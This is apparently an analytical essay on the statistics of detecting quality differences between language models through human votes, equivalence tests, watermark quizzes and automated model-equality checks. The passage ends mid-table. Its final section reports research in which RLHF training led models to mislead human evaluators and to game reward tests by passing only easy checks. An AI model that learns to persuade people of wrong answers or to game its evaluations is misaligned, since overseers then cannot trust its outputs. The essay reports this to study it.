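Weber's law holds that the just noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the starting amount. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 204 grams to notice a change from 200. The law describes many sensations fairly well. If answer quality worked the same way, an improvement that was obvious between two weak models would be hard to notice between two strong ones.

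*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides the closest evidence, based on 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the study estimated how these scores affected votes, holding the model and the answer's style constant. A voter with average tastes would have only a 57% chance of choosing an answer scored 10 over one scored 7, but a 73% chance of choosing a 7 over a 3. Each point of accuracy is worth about 17 Elo points in the upper range and 44 in the lower.

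So the same step in score matters less near the top, as Weber's law would suggest. But the law also implies that each halving of the score should have the same effect, and the researchers estimate that falling from 8 to 4 lowers an answer's Elo rating by about 90 points, while falling from 4 to 2 lowers it by about 200.

It is hard to conclude much from that mismatch. Unlike weights, the scores have no true zero, so an answer scored 8 isn't twice as accurate as one scored 4. The scores are also uncertain in the middle of the range: of the answers that one AI judge scored from 4 to 6, a second AI judge put only 46% in that range. Votes also depend on how much people care about a difference as well as whether they notice it. A voter may spot the small error in an answer scored 7 and not mind it.

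Length would be easier to study, because a 400-word answer really is twice as long as a 200-word one. Fradkin and colleagues measure length on a logarithmic scale, which assumes, without testing, that equal ratios of length matter equally.

### Variation between a model's own answers

Variation among a model's own answers adds to the noise in readers' perception. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

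d′ = difference between the averages / √(variance of perception + variance of answers)

Variation in the quality of a model's answers makes differences between models harder to detect, because a single answer is weaker evidence about the model that wrote it. Suppose d-prime would be 1.0 if every answer matched its model's average quality. If the answers vary as much as readers' impressions of any one answer, d-prime falls to 0.71, even though the models' average quality and the readers' perception are unchanged. The success rate falls from 76% to 69% in 2-AFC and from 42% to 38% in the triangle test. The number of trials needed for 90% power rises from 28 to 55 in 2-AFC and from 276 to about 1,000 in the triangle test.

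Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each, then used their analysis of Arena votes to estimate how much an average voter would like each answer. When a model answered the same prompt repeatedly, its estimated scores had a standard deviation equivalent to 97 Elo points. A model's advantage over other models also varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 94 points. The score of a single answer therefore depends about as much on luck as on how well the model handles that prompt.

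In a vote between two answers, this luck is small compared with the randomness that the researchers attribute to voters, which has a standard deviation of about 315 Elo points. Adding the luck of both answers raises the total standard deviation to about 344 points, which lowers d-prime by only about 8%. The true reduction may be larger because, as the researchers acknowledge, some of the randomness they attribute to voters may come from features of the answers that they didn't measure.

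Accuracy varies much more within models than between them. Among the 20 models with the most answers, each model's average accuracy score fell between 6.5 and 8.8. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variance in scores, which leaves a standard deviation of about 2.9 points among answers from the same model. If a reader compared answers to unrelated prompts from the best and worst of these models, d-prime would be only about 0.8 (2.3 / 2.9), even if the reader perceived accuracy perfectly.

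Judges can notice a difference between two models more easily when both answer the same prompt. A hard prompt tends to lower the quality of both answers, so the judge's impressions of them are correlated and the difference between those impressions varies less. With a correlation of 0.5, judges who would be right 76% of the time if the impressions were uncorrelated are right 84% of the time. Thurstone's original model allowed for this correlation, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies that version to chatbot votes.

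Using more uniform prompts also seems to make differences easier to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found larger preference margins on curated benchmarks, where the variance between prompts was lower by a factor of 1.5. A d-prime for two language models therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models, and may not carry over to other prompts.

### Where the assumptions fail

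ASTM (2020) limits its standard method for calculating d-prime to a single attribute, with equal noise for both products. Comparisons between language models can easily violate both conditions. Converting d-prime to an Elo gap also requires that people agree on whether more or less of the attribute is better.

If quality lay on a single scale, the distances along it would add up. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that an AI model had written to three specified levels of quality. In one subset of 300 comparisons, the lawyers preferred documents at the top level, "excellent", to those one level lower 64% of the time (a d-prime of about 0.51) and to those two levels lower 74% of the time (about 0.93). These figures fit a single scale with roughly equal steps.

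However, the better documents were almost always longer too. The researchers regenerated the lower-quality document in each of these pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and the same lawyers judged the pairs again. They chose the excellent document 44% of the time, down from 70%. Longer documents may contain more useful material, so the lawyers weren't necessarily making a mistake. But their choices depended on something besides the specified level of quality, so the d-prime of 0.93 doesn't measure that level alone.

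Votes among many language models also depart from a single scale. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) reports a test of whether Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model fit comparisons between language models. The share of resampled datasets that deviated by more than the test's cutoff rose from about 10% with few language models to about 60% with 21.

Extra dimensions cause more trouble in a triangle test than in 2-AFC, because a judge looking for the odd answer doesn't know which dimensions to ignore.

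Unequal noise can make d-prime misleading even on a single dimension. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but readers' impressions of one vary twice as much because it is sometimes brilliant and sometimes poor. A preference vote between them would split evenly. In a triangle test with balanced orders, judges would be right about 37% of the time. An experimenter who assumed equal noise would convert that into a d-prime of about 0.67 and wrongly infer a difference in average quality, when the judges had detected that one model is less consistent.

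The assumption that everyone prefers the same direction is often wrong. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of Arena users prefer an answer without a table to an otherwise identical one with a table, and that 46% dislike emoji. Suppose all readers perceive some feature with a d-prime of 1, but 42% of them dislike it. The version with more of the feature gets 54% of the votes (0.58 × 0.76 + 0.42 × 0.24), a lead of about 29 Elo points. Using the conversion table to estimate d-prime from that lead would give about 0.15 instead of 1.

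*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) describes an experiment on software that cleans up noisy recordings, which measured whether listeners could tell two versions apart and whether they preferred one. Listeners had a preference in 68% of trials, slightly less often than they could tell the versions apart. For some pairs of systems, they usually had a preference but did not agree on which system was better.

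Readers of AI-written prose disagree as well. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared the writing of reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, with that of non-reasoning models. Most preferred DeepSeek-V3 to its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, but readers disagreed with each other in all three of the study's comparisons.

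## What it means when people find no difference

Suppose 100 people compare two versions of a model without knowing which is which, and 54 of them prefer the new one. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time, so the developer reports that people found no difference. But if 56% of all users prefer the new version, which is equivalent to a lead of 42 Elo points, a test of this size would miss that preference about four times in five. The result is therefore consistent with either equal versions or a real preference of that size.

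### How many votes a preference needs

If people have no preference, the new version's share of n independent votes has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 5 percentage points for 100 votes. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm reports a preference when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the test to succeed 90% of the time, the true share has to lie another 1.28 standard errors further out. If m is the preference margin, written as a fraction, then:

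m = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n), which gives n ≈ 2.63 / m²

| True share | Elo gap | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 42 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 |
| 56% | 42 | 731 |
| 52.8% | 20 | about 3,350 |
| 50.5% | 3 | about 105,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. A preference test needs more votes than a 2-AFC test needs trials for the same margin, because either version might win and the experimenter has to look for a departure in both directions. Detecting a success rate of 63.8% takes 109 trials in a 2-AFC test, while detecting the same share in a preference test takes 138 votes.

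A share of 52.8% corresponds to a d-prime of only 0.1. Someone who judged ten pairs of answers a day would take eleven months to judge 3,350 pairs, and would choose the better-liked version about 188 more times than the other. Nobody would notice that in daily use, but a website with thousands of voters can collect enough judgments in an afternoon to establish that the preference exists.

### How often comparisons are this close

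Lee applied the formula to four collections of human votes. These include MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of two-turn questions, and BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code before choosing.

| Collection | Comparisons | Share with a margin of 10 points or less | Median margin among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 pairs of models | 18% | 7.2 points |
| MT-Bench | 15 pairs of models | 20% | 3.7 points |
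| Pick-a-Pic (images) | 5,016 pairs of models, each on one prompt | 14% | 4.5 points |
| BigCodeArena | 66 pairs of models | 41% | 4.9 points |

Most of the Chatbot Arena comparisons were easy. The median vote was 82 to 18, which is 32 points from an even split and takes only 26 votes to detect. The six close pairs would typically need about 500 votes, and the three close pairs on MT-Bench about 1,900. Lee included only Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, and pairs with a clear winner tended to have more votes. A developer comparing one version of a model with the next would probably see smaller margins.

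The image and code figures are less reliable because Lee accepted comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, an evenly matched pair would show a margin above 10 points about a third of the time, and a pair in which 70% of people prefer one side would show a margin of 10 points or less about as often.

On Chatbot Arena, where the counts were larger, margins based on the first 50 votes agreed closely with the final margins (rank correlation of 0.93). More votes mostly made the estimates more precise and did not turn close pairs into ones with a clear winner.

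Lee proves that when people's preference between two versions is about equally strong on every kind of prompt, an experimenter can't save many votes by concentrating on the prompts where the versions differ most. The best plan is then to give each kind of prompt votes in proportion to how common it is.

Concentrating votes on certain kinds of prompt helps if the difference is confined to them. Suppose people prefer the new version 80% of the time on coding prompts, which make up a tenth of the total, and have no preference on the rest. The new version then wins 53% of votes overall. Detecting the difference takes about 2,900 votes across all prompts, but only about 30 on coding prompts. The experimenter has to find the right prompts first, though. Lee's procedure assigns some votes to every kind of prompt, then assigns the rest to the kinds with the largest margins. When Lee tested the procedure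 by replaying recorded votes, it brought no gain on Chatbot Arena, but on MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%.

Lee's calculations leave out ties, which made up 11% of the votes in the median Arena pair and 21% in the median close pair. The formula therefore gives the number of decisive votes needed. If 21% of votes are ties, an experimenter who needs 731 decisive votes has to collect about 925 votes in total.

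Lee also tried counting each tie as half a vote for each side. This reduced the margins, so Lee concluded that an experimenter would need more votes. That conclusion overestimates the votes needed, because scoring ties as half-votes also reduces the variation among votes. In the example, the formula gives about 1,170 votes with the smaller margin, but accounting for the smaller variation brings the number back to 925.

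### Many votes from few people

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. Somebody who likes tables will keep choosing the version that uses more of them, so that person's second vote partly repeats the first. If r raters cast k votes each, and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of votes = rk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Fifteen raters who cast 49 votes each produce 735 votes, which would be enough to detect a 56% preference if the votes were independent. If the correlation ρ between votes from the same rater is 0.1, they are worth only about 127 independent votes. No matter how many more votes the fifteen raters cast, the effective number can't exceed r/ρ, where r is the number of raters, which is 150 here. The experimenter would do much better to recruit 735 people and ask each for one vote.

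Lee checked whether votes on the same prompt were correlated and found almost no effect. But more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, and the check did not group votes by voter, so it could not reveal the habits of frequent voters. Lee also worked out an extreme case in which every vote is correlated with every other, as might happen if all voters came from one online community. In that case, with a correlation of just 0.001, no number of votes would reliably detect a 5-point margin.

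### Showing that a difference is small

A developer who wants to show that an update changed nothing important needs an equivalence test. Before seeing any data, the experimenter sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the data rule out both a decline and an improvement of at least that size. In practice, the experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies inside the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that this reverses the burden of proof, so a small, noisy study can no longer succeed just by failing to find a difference.

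Suppose the developer decides beforehand that any share between 48% and 52% is close enough to even.

| Votes for the new version | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 260 of 500 | 48.3% to 55.7% | Neither a preference nor equivalence |
| 5,030 of 10,000 | 49.5% to 51.1% | Equivalence |
| 50,600 of 100,000 | 50.3% to 50.9% | A real preference, too small to matter |

When people like two versions equally, the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of showing equivalence is about 2.71 divided by the square of the margin. A margin of 2 points (0.02) requires about 6,800 votes. If the true share is 51%, it is only one point from the edge of the margin, and the experimenter needs about 21,400 votes.

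*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives an example of the last row of the table. It compares people's ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The systems count as equivalent because the whole interval lies inside the margin, even though the interval just excludes zero.

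An equivalence test can pass almost any difference if its margin is wide enough. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models tested for equivalence passed, even though four of them had detectable gaps between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. Ten points may be reasonable for checking that two sets of puzzles are about equally hard, but a company that applied the same margin to a model update could call a drop from 80% to 75% correct "equivalent".

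Researchers often choose margins from the spread of the scores. The translation study chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that was about a fifth of a standard deviation. A margin chosen this way can show that a difference is small compared with the usual variation, but not that it is harmless. Some researchers instead calculate the smallest margin their data would satisfy after the fact. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures only as bounds on how large an effect could be, because nobody had decided beforehand that effects of that size were unimportant.

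Testing whether two models are equally capable, rather than equally liked, requires tasks with an answer key and a margin for how much the models' shares of correctly completed tasks can differ while still counting as equivalent.

### Watermarked text

Watermarking is a useful example because there are theoretical reasons to expect no difference in quality. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot. For each token (a word or part of a word), SynthID-Text draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities and chooses among them using scores calculated from a secret key and the previous four tokens. Anyone with the key can check whether a text has unusually high scores. The version used for Gemini preserves each token's original probability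 on average over the random seeds it generates from the key and the preceding text.

Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Over about 20 million responses, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up differed by 0.01% and the share that were thumbs-down by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that the difference in quality was negligible.

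The random assignment makes this a strong design, but the paper's main text doesn't give an equivalence margin or the number of responses, out of 20 million, that received a rating. Assuming about 70% of the ratings were positive, the 95% interval would extend about 0.04 percentage points either side of the estimate if every response was rated, and about 0.4 points if only one in a hundred was. Either interval would rule out a large change in how people rated the answers, but wouldn't show whether people could tell the versions apart, since each user rated a single answer without seeing the alternative.

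The researchers also asked raters to compare watermarked and ordinary answers side by side for 3,000 questions. They found no significant preference on any of five qualities, including correctness. If each question produced one vote and a third of the votes were ties, this test would have had a 90% chance of detecting a margin of 3.6 points.

Goedecke's blog post *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes a 2026 quiz that comes closer to a discrimination test. In each of ten questions, readers saw three answers from the same model and tried to pick the one watermarked with SynthID-Text. Guessing gives an average of 3.33 correct answers.

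The first 278 people averaged 3.92 out of 10, but unusually many scored exactly 6. Goedecke found that the marked answer was in position A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always chose A scored 6. After a reshuffle, 73 people averaged 3.4, and Goedecke concluded that readers were guessing. But 73 people were too few to rule out a modest difference. Even if their 730 choices were independent, the quiz could reliably detect only a d-prime of about 0.75 or higher. At a d-prime of 0.75, people who knew what quality to look for would pick the marked answer out of three about 56% of the time.

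After about 4,700 people had taken the quiz, the average score was 3.44, only a tenth of a question above chance but 4.9 standard errors above it. Goedecke suggests that people who chose A for every question, and so scored 4 in the reshuffled quiz, raised the average. They would have to be 16% of participants to explain the whole excess. The cluster in the first round suggests that about 13% of people answered that way, which would explain most of it.

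Everyone also judged the same ten sets of answers, so the average could have been raised by a watermarked answer that stood out for an unrelated reason, like the poem among prose in the earlier triangle test. Finding out whether readers do better than chance on other watermarked text would require testing them on new answers.

### A test that needs no readers

A computer can compare far more answers than a panel can read. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for checking whether a company that sells access to a model is really running the model it advertises. It works in four steps:

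1. Collect several answers to each prompt from a reference copy of the model and from the company's service.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and count the positions at which they match.
3. Add the average similarity among the reference answers to the average similarity among the service's answers, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups.
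4. Repeat the calculation many times with two groups of answers from the reference copy, to see how large the result gets by chance.

If answers within each group match at 30% of positions and answers from different groups match at 26%, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08. Two groups from the same model would give a result close to zero. Like the degree-of-difference test, the method allows for ordinary variation among a model's own answers.

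In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected the altered models with a median power of 77.4%. The alterations were watermarking (by an older method than SynthID-Text) and quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. The test flagged 11 services, some of which were further from Meta's original than a different model would have been.

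A service that passes the test may still be different. When the researchers had to compare characters instead of tokens, as they did for the commercial services, the test detected a model quantized to 8 bits only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. A computer's failure to find a difference is therefore no better proof that two models are the same than a human panel's failure to find one.

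A service that fails the test is not necessarily worse, either. On a set of programming problems, services whose text differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but text distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies also change a model's output, for example by adding a system prompt or adjusting how randomly it picks words. A dishonest company might send only a tenth of its customers' requests to a cheaper model, which nobody could detect from a single answer. With the threshold set high enough to tolerate honest variation, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect this substitution with 200 requests.

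The *API-TAIL* method instead checks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. It detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

### The same average, different answers

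Quantizing a model can also change its answers while barely changing its score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared several models with their quantized versions. Average accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of change nearly cancelled out because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. A small disturbance is therefore more likely to change a given wrong answer than a given right one, which makes up for there being fewer wrong answers.

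*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of answers that changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Singh also compared two methods of quantizing the same model on 1,000 maths problems. One version scored 74.3% and the other 73.7%. Between the first and the second, about 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends testing for a loss of accuracy by looking only at the questions whose answers changed, since equally accurate models should gain and lose about equally often. Here there were about 91 losses and 85 gains, which is no evidence of a difference.

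Finding no difference doesn't establish equivalence. Singh calculates that showing the two versions to be within 2 points of each other with 80% power would take 2,730 problems, but that many would give only about 60% power, because the estimated difference can fall outside the margin in either direction. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780 problems. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

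Two models that get the same number of tasks right in a set are equally capable on that set, no matter how many of their individual answers differ. Dutta and colleagues added a little random noise to one model's internal numbers. Its accuracy on maths problems fell by only 0.4 points, but 8.2% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Such changes matter to someone who checked that the old version handled a particular task and now relies on the new version to do it.

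An average over several kinds of task can hide a loss in one of them. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested 13 quantized versions of one Llama model on five benchmarks. The original model averaged 69.5 and the smallest 3-bit version averaged 65.5. That version's score fell by 9.3 points on maths problems but by only 0.6 on a test of common sense. Someone who used it for everyday conversation might not notice that it had become worse at maths.

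The effect on longer answers is less clear. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations on MT-Bench. All six quantized versions of the largest Llama model scored below the original, by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of ten, but some quantized versions of a smaller Llama scored above the unquantized version. MT-Bench has only 80 questions and the judge was an AI, so these results are weak evidence about what people would notice.

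### Does an unnoticed difference matter?

For some uses, a difference that no user notices is unimportant, because a chatbot exists to serve its users. If people can't tell two versions' birthday greetings apart and like them equally, there is little else about the greetings to measure. A company may also reasonably accept a change that nobody notices if the new model costs half as much to run.

People may fail to notice a difference because failures are rare. Suppose the old version makes a serious mistake in 1 answer out of 1,000 and the new one in 3. Someone who reads 50 answers from each has a 95% chance of seeing no serious mistakes from the old version and an 86% chance of seeing none from the new one, so most people who try both will see none at all. Yet over ten million answers, the new version would make about 20,000 more serious mistakes.

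Preference votes are an inefficient way to find this difference, even if voters recognise every mistake. If they choose at random whenever both answers are correct, the old version wins 50.1% of the votes, and detecting that margin takes about 2.6 million votes. Grading against an answer key would take about 10,500 answers from each version. Voting could be as efficient as grading if voters always declared a tie when both answers were correct, but people often choose a winner even between identical samples.

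The harm a mistake does matters as well as its frequency. Two extra failures per 1,000 answers may be acceptable in restaurant suggestions but not in drug doses, so a sensible equivalence margin depends on what people do with the answers and which parts they rely on. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026) describes medical models that choose the right answer about as often after quantization but give worse supporting explanations. A doctor who reads only the conclusion would miss the change, and one who uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the conclusion could be misled.

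Other failures appear only after the vote. A reader can approve a program that works today and loses data next month. Small differences also accumulate over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and one failed step ruins the result, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. At 99.7% per step, it succeeds about 74% of the time. A person comparing single steps would be very unlikely to notice the difference, but over 100 such tasks the less reliable model would fail about 16 more times.

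The person who reads the answer may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A recruiter who uses a model to summarise job applications may find two versions equally good, even though one leaves out qualifications more often. The applicants who lose interviews because of these omissions never see the summaries.

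## When a capability gap shows in the answers people read

A difference in capability can affect a vote only if one model gets the prompt right, the other gets it wrong, and the rater can tell which is right. If a student asks two models for the capital of France, both will say Paris, so the student's vote will depend on something else. If the student asks for a difficult integral and one model makes an error, the error will affect the vote only if the student notices it.

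### From a capability gap to a vote margin

Suppose the new model alone is right on a share g of prompts, and on those prompts raters choose its answer with probability a. On every other prompt the two models are both right or both wrong, and the votes split evenly. Then:

share of votes for the new model = g × a + (1 − g) × ½ = ½ + g(a − ½)

The preference margin is therefore g(a − ½). If g is 0.10 and a is 0.8, the margin is 0.03, so the new model wins 53% of the votes. An experimenter needs about 2,900 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the preference.

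The value of a includes lucky guesses. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer and the other 40% guess, a is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. As fewer raters recognise it, a falls towards one half and the number of votes rises steeply. For g = 0.10:

| Raters choose the correct answer (a) | New model's share | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | about 1,050 |
| 80% | 53% | about 2,900 |
| 70% | 52% | about 6,600 |
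| 60% | 51% | about 26,300 |
| 55% | 50.5% | about 105,000 |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

In practice the old model will also be right on some prompts where the new one is wrong. If the share of such prompts is h, the margin becomes (g − h)(a − ½). Prompts that both models get right add equally to both scores, so g − h is the capability difference. Even with perfect raters, the margin is therefore only half the capability difference. If the new model gets 80% of prompts right and the old one 70%, the new model wins at most 55% of the votes.

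Grading against an answer key is much more efficient. If the new model correctly answers every prompt the old one does, grading both on about 90 prompts gives a 90% chance of detecting the same 10-point gap.

The formula assumes that votes split evenly when neither model is more correct. But voters also respond to style, which can widen the margin or cancel it.

### Prompts that separate two models

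The size of the gap between the same two models depends on the prompts. On easy questions, both may be right almost every time, so voting is a very inefficient way to separate them, as with the rare serious mistakes described earlier. On hard questions, the models might score 70% and 40%. If raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time, the margin is 9 points and about 325 votes are enough to separate the models.

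But hard questions are often hard for raters to check. If *a* drops to 0.55 on the hard questions, the margin is only 1.5 points, and the experimenter needs about 11,700 votes. The best prompts for a vote are hard to answer but easy to check. A large Sudoku is one example, because anyone can confirm that a completed grid has no repeated digits.

Many prompts can't reveal a difference in capability between models. *DualEval* (2026), which combines benchmark results with arena-style comparisons, reports that many test items were far too easy or too hard for the models it evaluated. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, although a greeting has no wrong answer.

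Jung and colleagues also provide rough real-world values for g and a. They selected 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer and had two AI models mark the replies. The two markers agreed on 2,143 of these comparisons:

- In 67%, both answers were correct. Voters still picked a winner in 56% of these cases.
- In 23%, exactly one answer was correct. Voters chose it 74% of the time.
- In the remaining 10%, both answers were wrong.

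Voters tended to go wrong on complex formulas and on calculations that demand precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

The 74% is only an estimate of a. If some of the other 26% were ties, counting each tie as half a vote would raise the estimate. But voters may have done worse on the 630 comparisons where the AI markers disagreed, since many of those were probably difficult. The markers could also have agreed on a wrong verdict.

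The 23% covers many pairs of models and counts successes by either side, so it corresponds to g + h. If one model had all of those successes, the margin would be 5.5 points, and detecting it would take about 860 votes. If one model alone was right on 13% of prompts and the other alone on 10%, the margin would be 0.7 points, and detecting it would take about 51,000 votes.

Mixing in prompts on which the models don't differ dilutes the gap, as in the earlier coding example. The 2,773 mathematical prompts were about 2% of the dataset, so even a 5.5-point margin on them would shrink to about 0.1 points overall. Detecting a margin that small would take about two million votes from the general pool.

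Rankings for particular kinds of prompt can therefore reveal strengths that an overall ranking hides. The model MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall in Jung and colleagues' analysis but first in mathematics, where it won 138 of 168 decisive votes. It ranked fourth for accuracy, so correctness probably explains some but not all of its success. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. According to an AI model's analysis, those wins came from handling structured data correctly and precisely, but such an analysis is weak evidence of why people voted as they did.

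### What a tie means

A tie vote may mean that the models are equally good, or that the prompt gave them no chance to differ. HUMAINE (Petrova et al.) illustrates the problem because it asked people several questions about the same conversation.

The researchers, who work for Prolific, recruited 23,404 participants through the company, which supplies paid volunteers for research. They divided the participants into 22 overlapping groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants typically exchanged six messages with each pair of models and spent about 15 minutes on the task. Together they gave 119,890 verdicts. An algorithm chose pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, which probably made ties more common than random pairing would have.

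The tie rate depended heavily on the question. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons for the overall winner, 17–20% for communication style, 32–39% for task performance and reasoning, and 65% for trust, ethics and safety. The ranges reflect differences between age groups. At least 55% of comparisons must therefore have had an overall winner but a tie on trust.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65%. The models may have become about equally safe, or open-ended chats may be a poor way to judge safety. They favour the second, and the conversations are consistent with it. An AI judge classed 71.5% of them as requests for information and rated 92.6% as having achieved their purpose. Someone who asks both models for a pasta recipe, for example, learns little about which one would give better advice in an emergency.

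A third possibility is that the models did differ in trustworthiness and participants couldn't see it. Health was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations, and participants could easily miss a confident but false medical claim. In the formula, *g* − *h* is zero if the models are equal, and *a* is one half if participants can't detect the errors. Both cases produce an even vote, and the tie rate can't distinguish between them.

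*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ties depend more on the prompt than on how close the two models are in ability. Across 106,000 Arena comparisons, the tie rate barely changed with the gap in the models' ratings, falling only slightly for the 10% of comparisons with the largest gaps. If ties showed that two models were equal, they should be more common between models with similar ratings. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, ties were 37% more likely on prompts that an AI model rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective.

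Tang and colleagues also tried ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings. This usually made the ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, including later ties. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. So a single tie seems to be poor evidence that two models are equally capable.

Researchers could test the explanations for HUMAINE's ties by choosing the topic, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a question that nobody can answer yet. If the tie rate on trust then fell sharply, the original conversations probably gave people too little basis for judging trust. If it stayed high, experts would need to check the answers before the researchers could conclude that the models were equal.

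Allowing ties can also make the decisive votes more informative. In Jung and colleagues' data, voters declined to pick a winner in 44% of cases where both answers were correct. Suppose voters decline at the same rate on all prompts where neither model has an advantage, with g = 0.10 and a = 0.8 as before. The new model's share of decisive votes rises from 53% to 55%, and the experimenter needs about 1,770 votes, including ties, instead of 2,900, because fewer random choices dilute the informative ones.

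### How well raters recognise errors

Few studies of preference votes measure a directly, but others ask people to judge whether a single answer is correct. Suppose raters accept a share H of correct answers and a share F of wrong ones. If they judge two answers independently and guess when both seem right or both seem wrong, then:

a = ½ + (H − F)/2

For a rater who accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, a is only 0.60. Accepting nearly everything gives a high success rate when most answers are correct, but it doesn't help the rater choose between a correct answer and a wrong one.

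In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with online research allowed. Individuals matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of the five or six people who checked each sentence matched it 80.6%. With practice, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. If raters are equally good at accepting true sentences and rejecting false ones, their accuracy equals a, so a would be about 0.75 for an unpractised individual.

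That is probably optimistic for an ordinary vote. Jain and colleagues pointed each participant to one sentence and asked whether it was true. An Arena voter reads two whole answers, must notice which sentence might be false, and may not bother to look it up. *Search Arena* (2025) reports a rougher check on ordinary voters. Three experts reviewed 100 votes on AI search tools and agreed with 68% of those that weren't ties. Chance agreement would be 50%, but many of the prompts had no single correct answer, so the 68% measures agreement more than accuracy.

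Having several people judge each answer makes the verdict more reliable, but comparing models this way takes more votes. With g = 0.10 and an a of 0.751, an experimenter needs about 4,200 individual votes, each on a different prompt. Majority verdicts with an a of 0.806 would require only about 2,800 prompts, but more than 15,000 votes.

An AI assistant can improve raters' accuracy or reduce it. On the 280 sentences that Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was least certain about, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the search results and quotations the AI had found raised this to 73.3%. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

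### Wrong answers that persuade

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that training models on human preferences could make raters worse at recognising errors. They tested small models from 2023 on two tasks with known answers. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

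The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. On QuALITY, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, to simulate evaluators who check only simple cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers approved | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
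|---|---|---|---|
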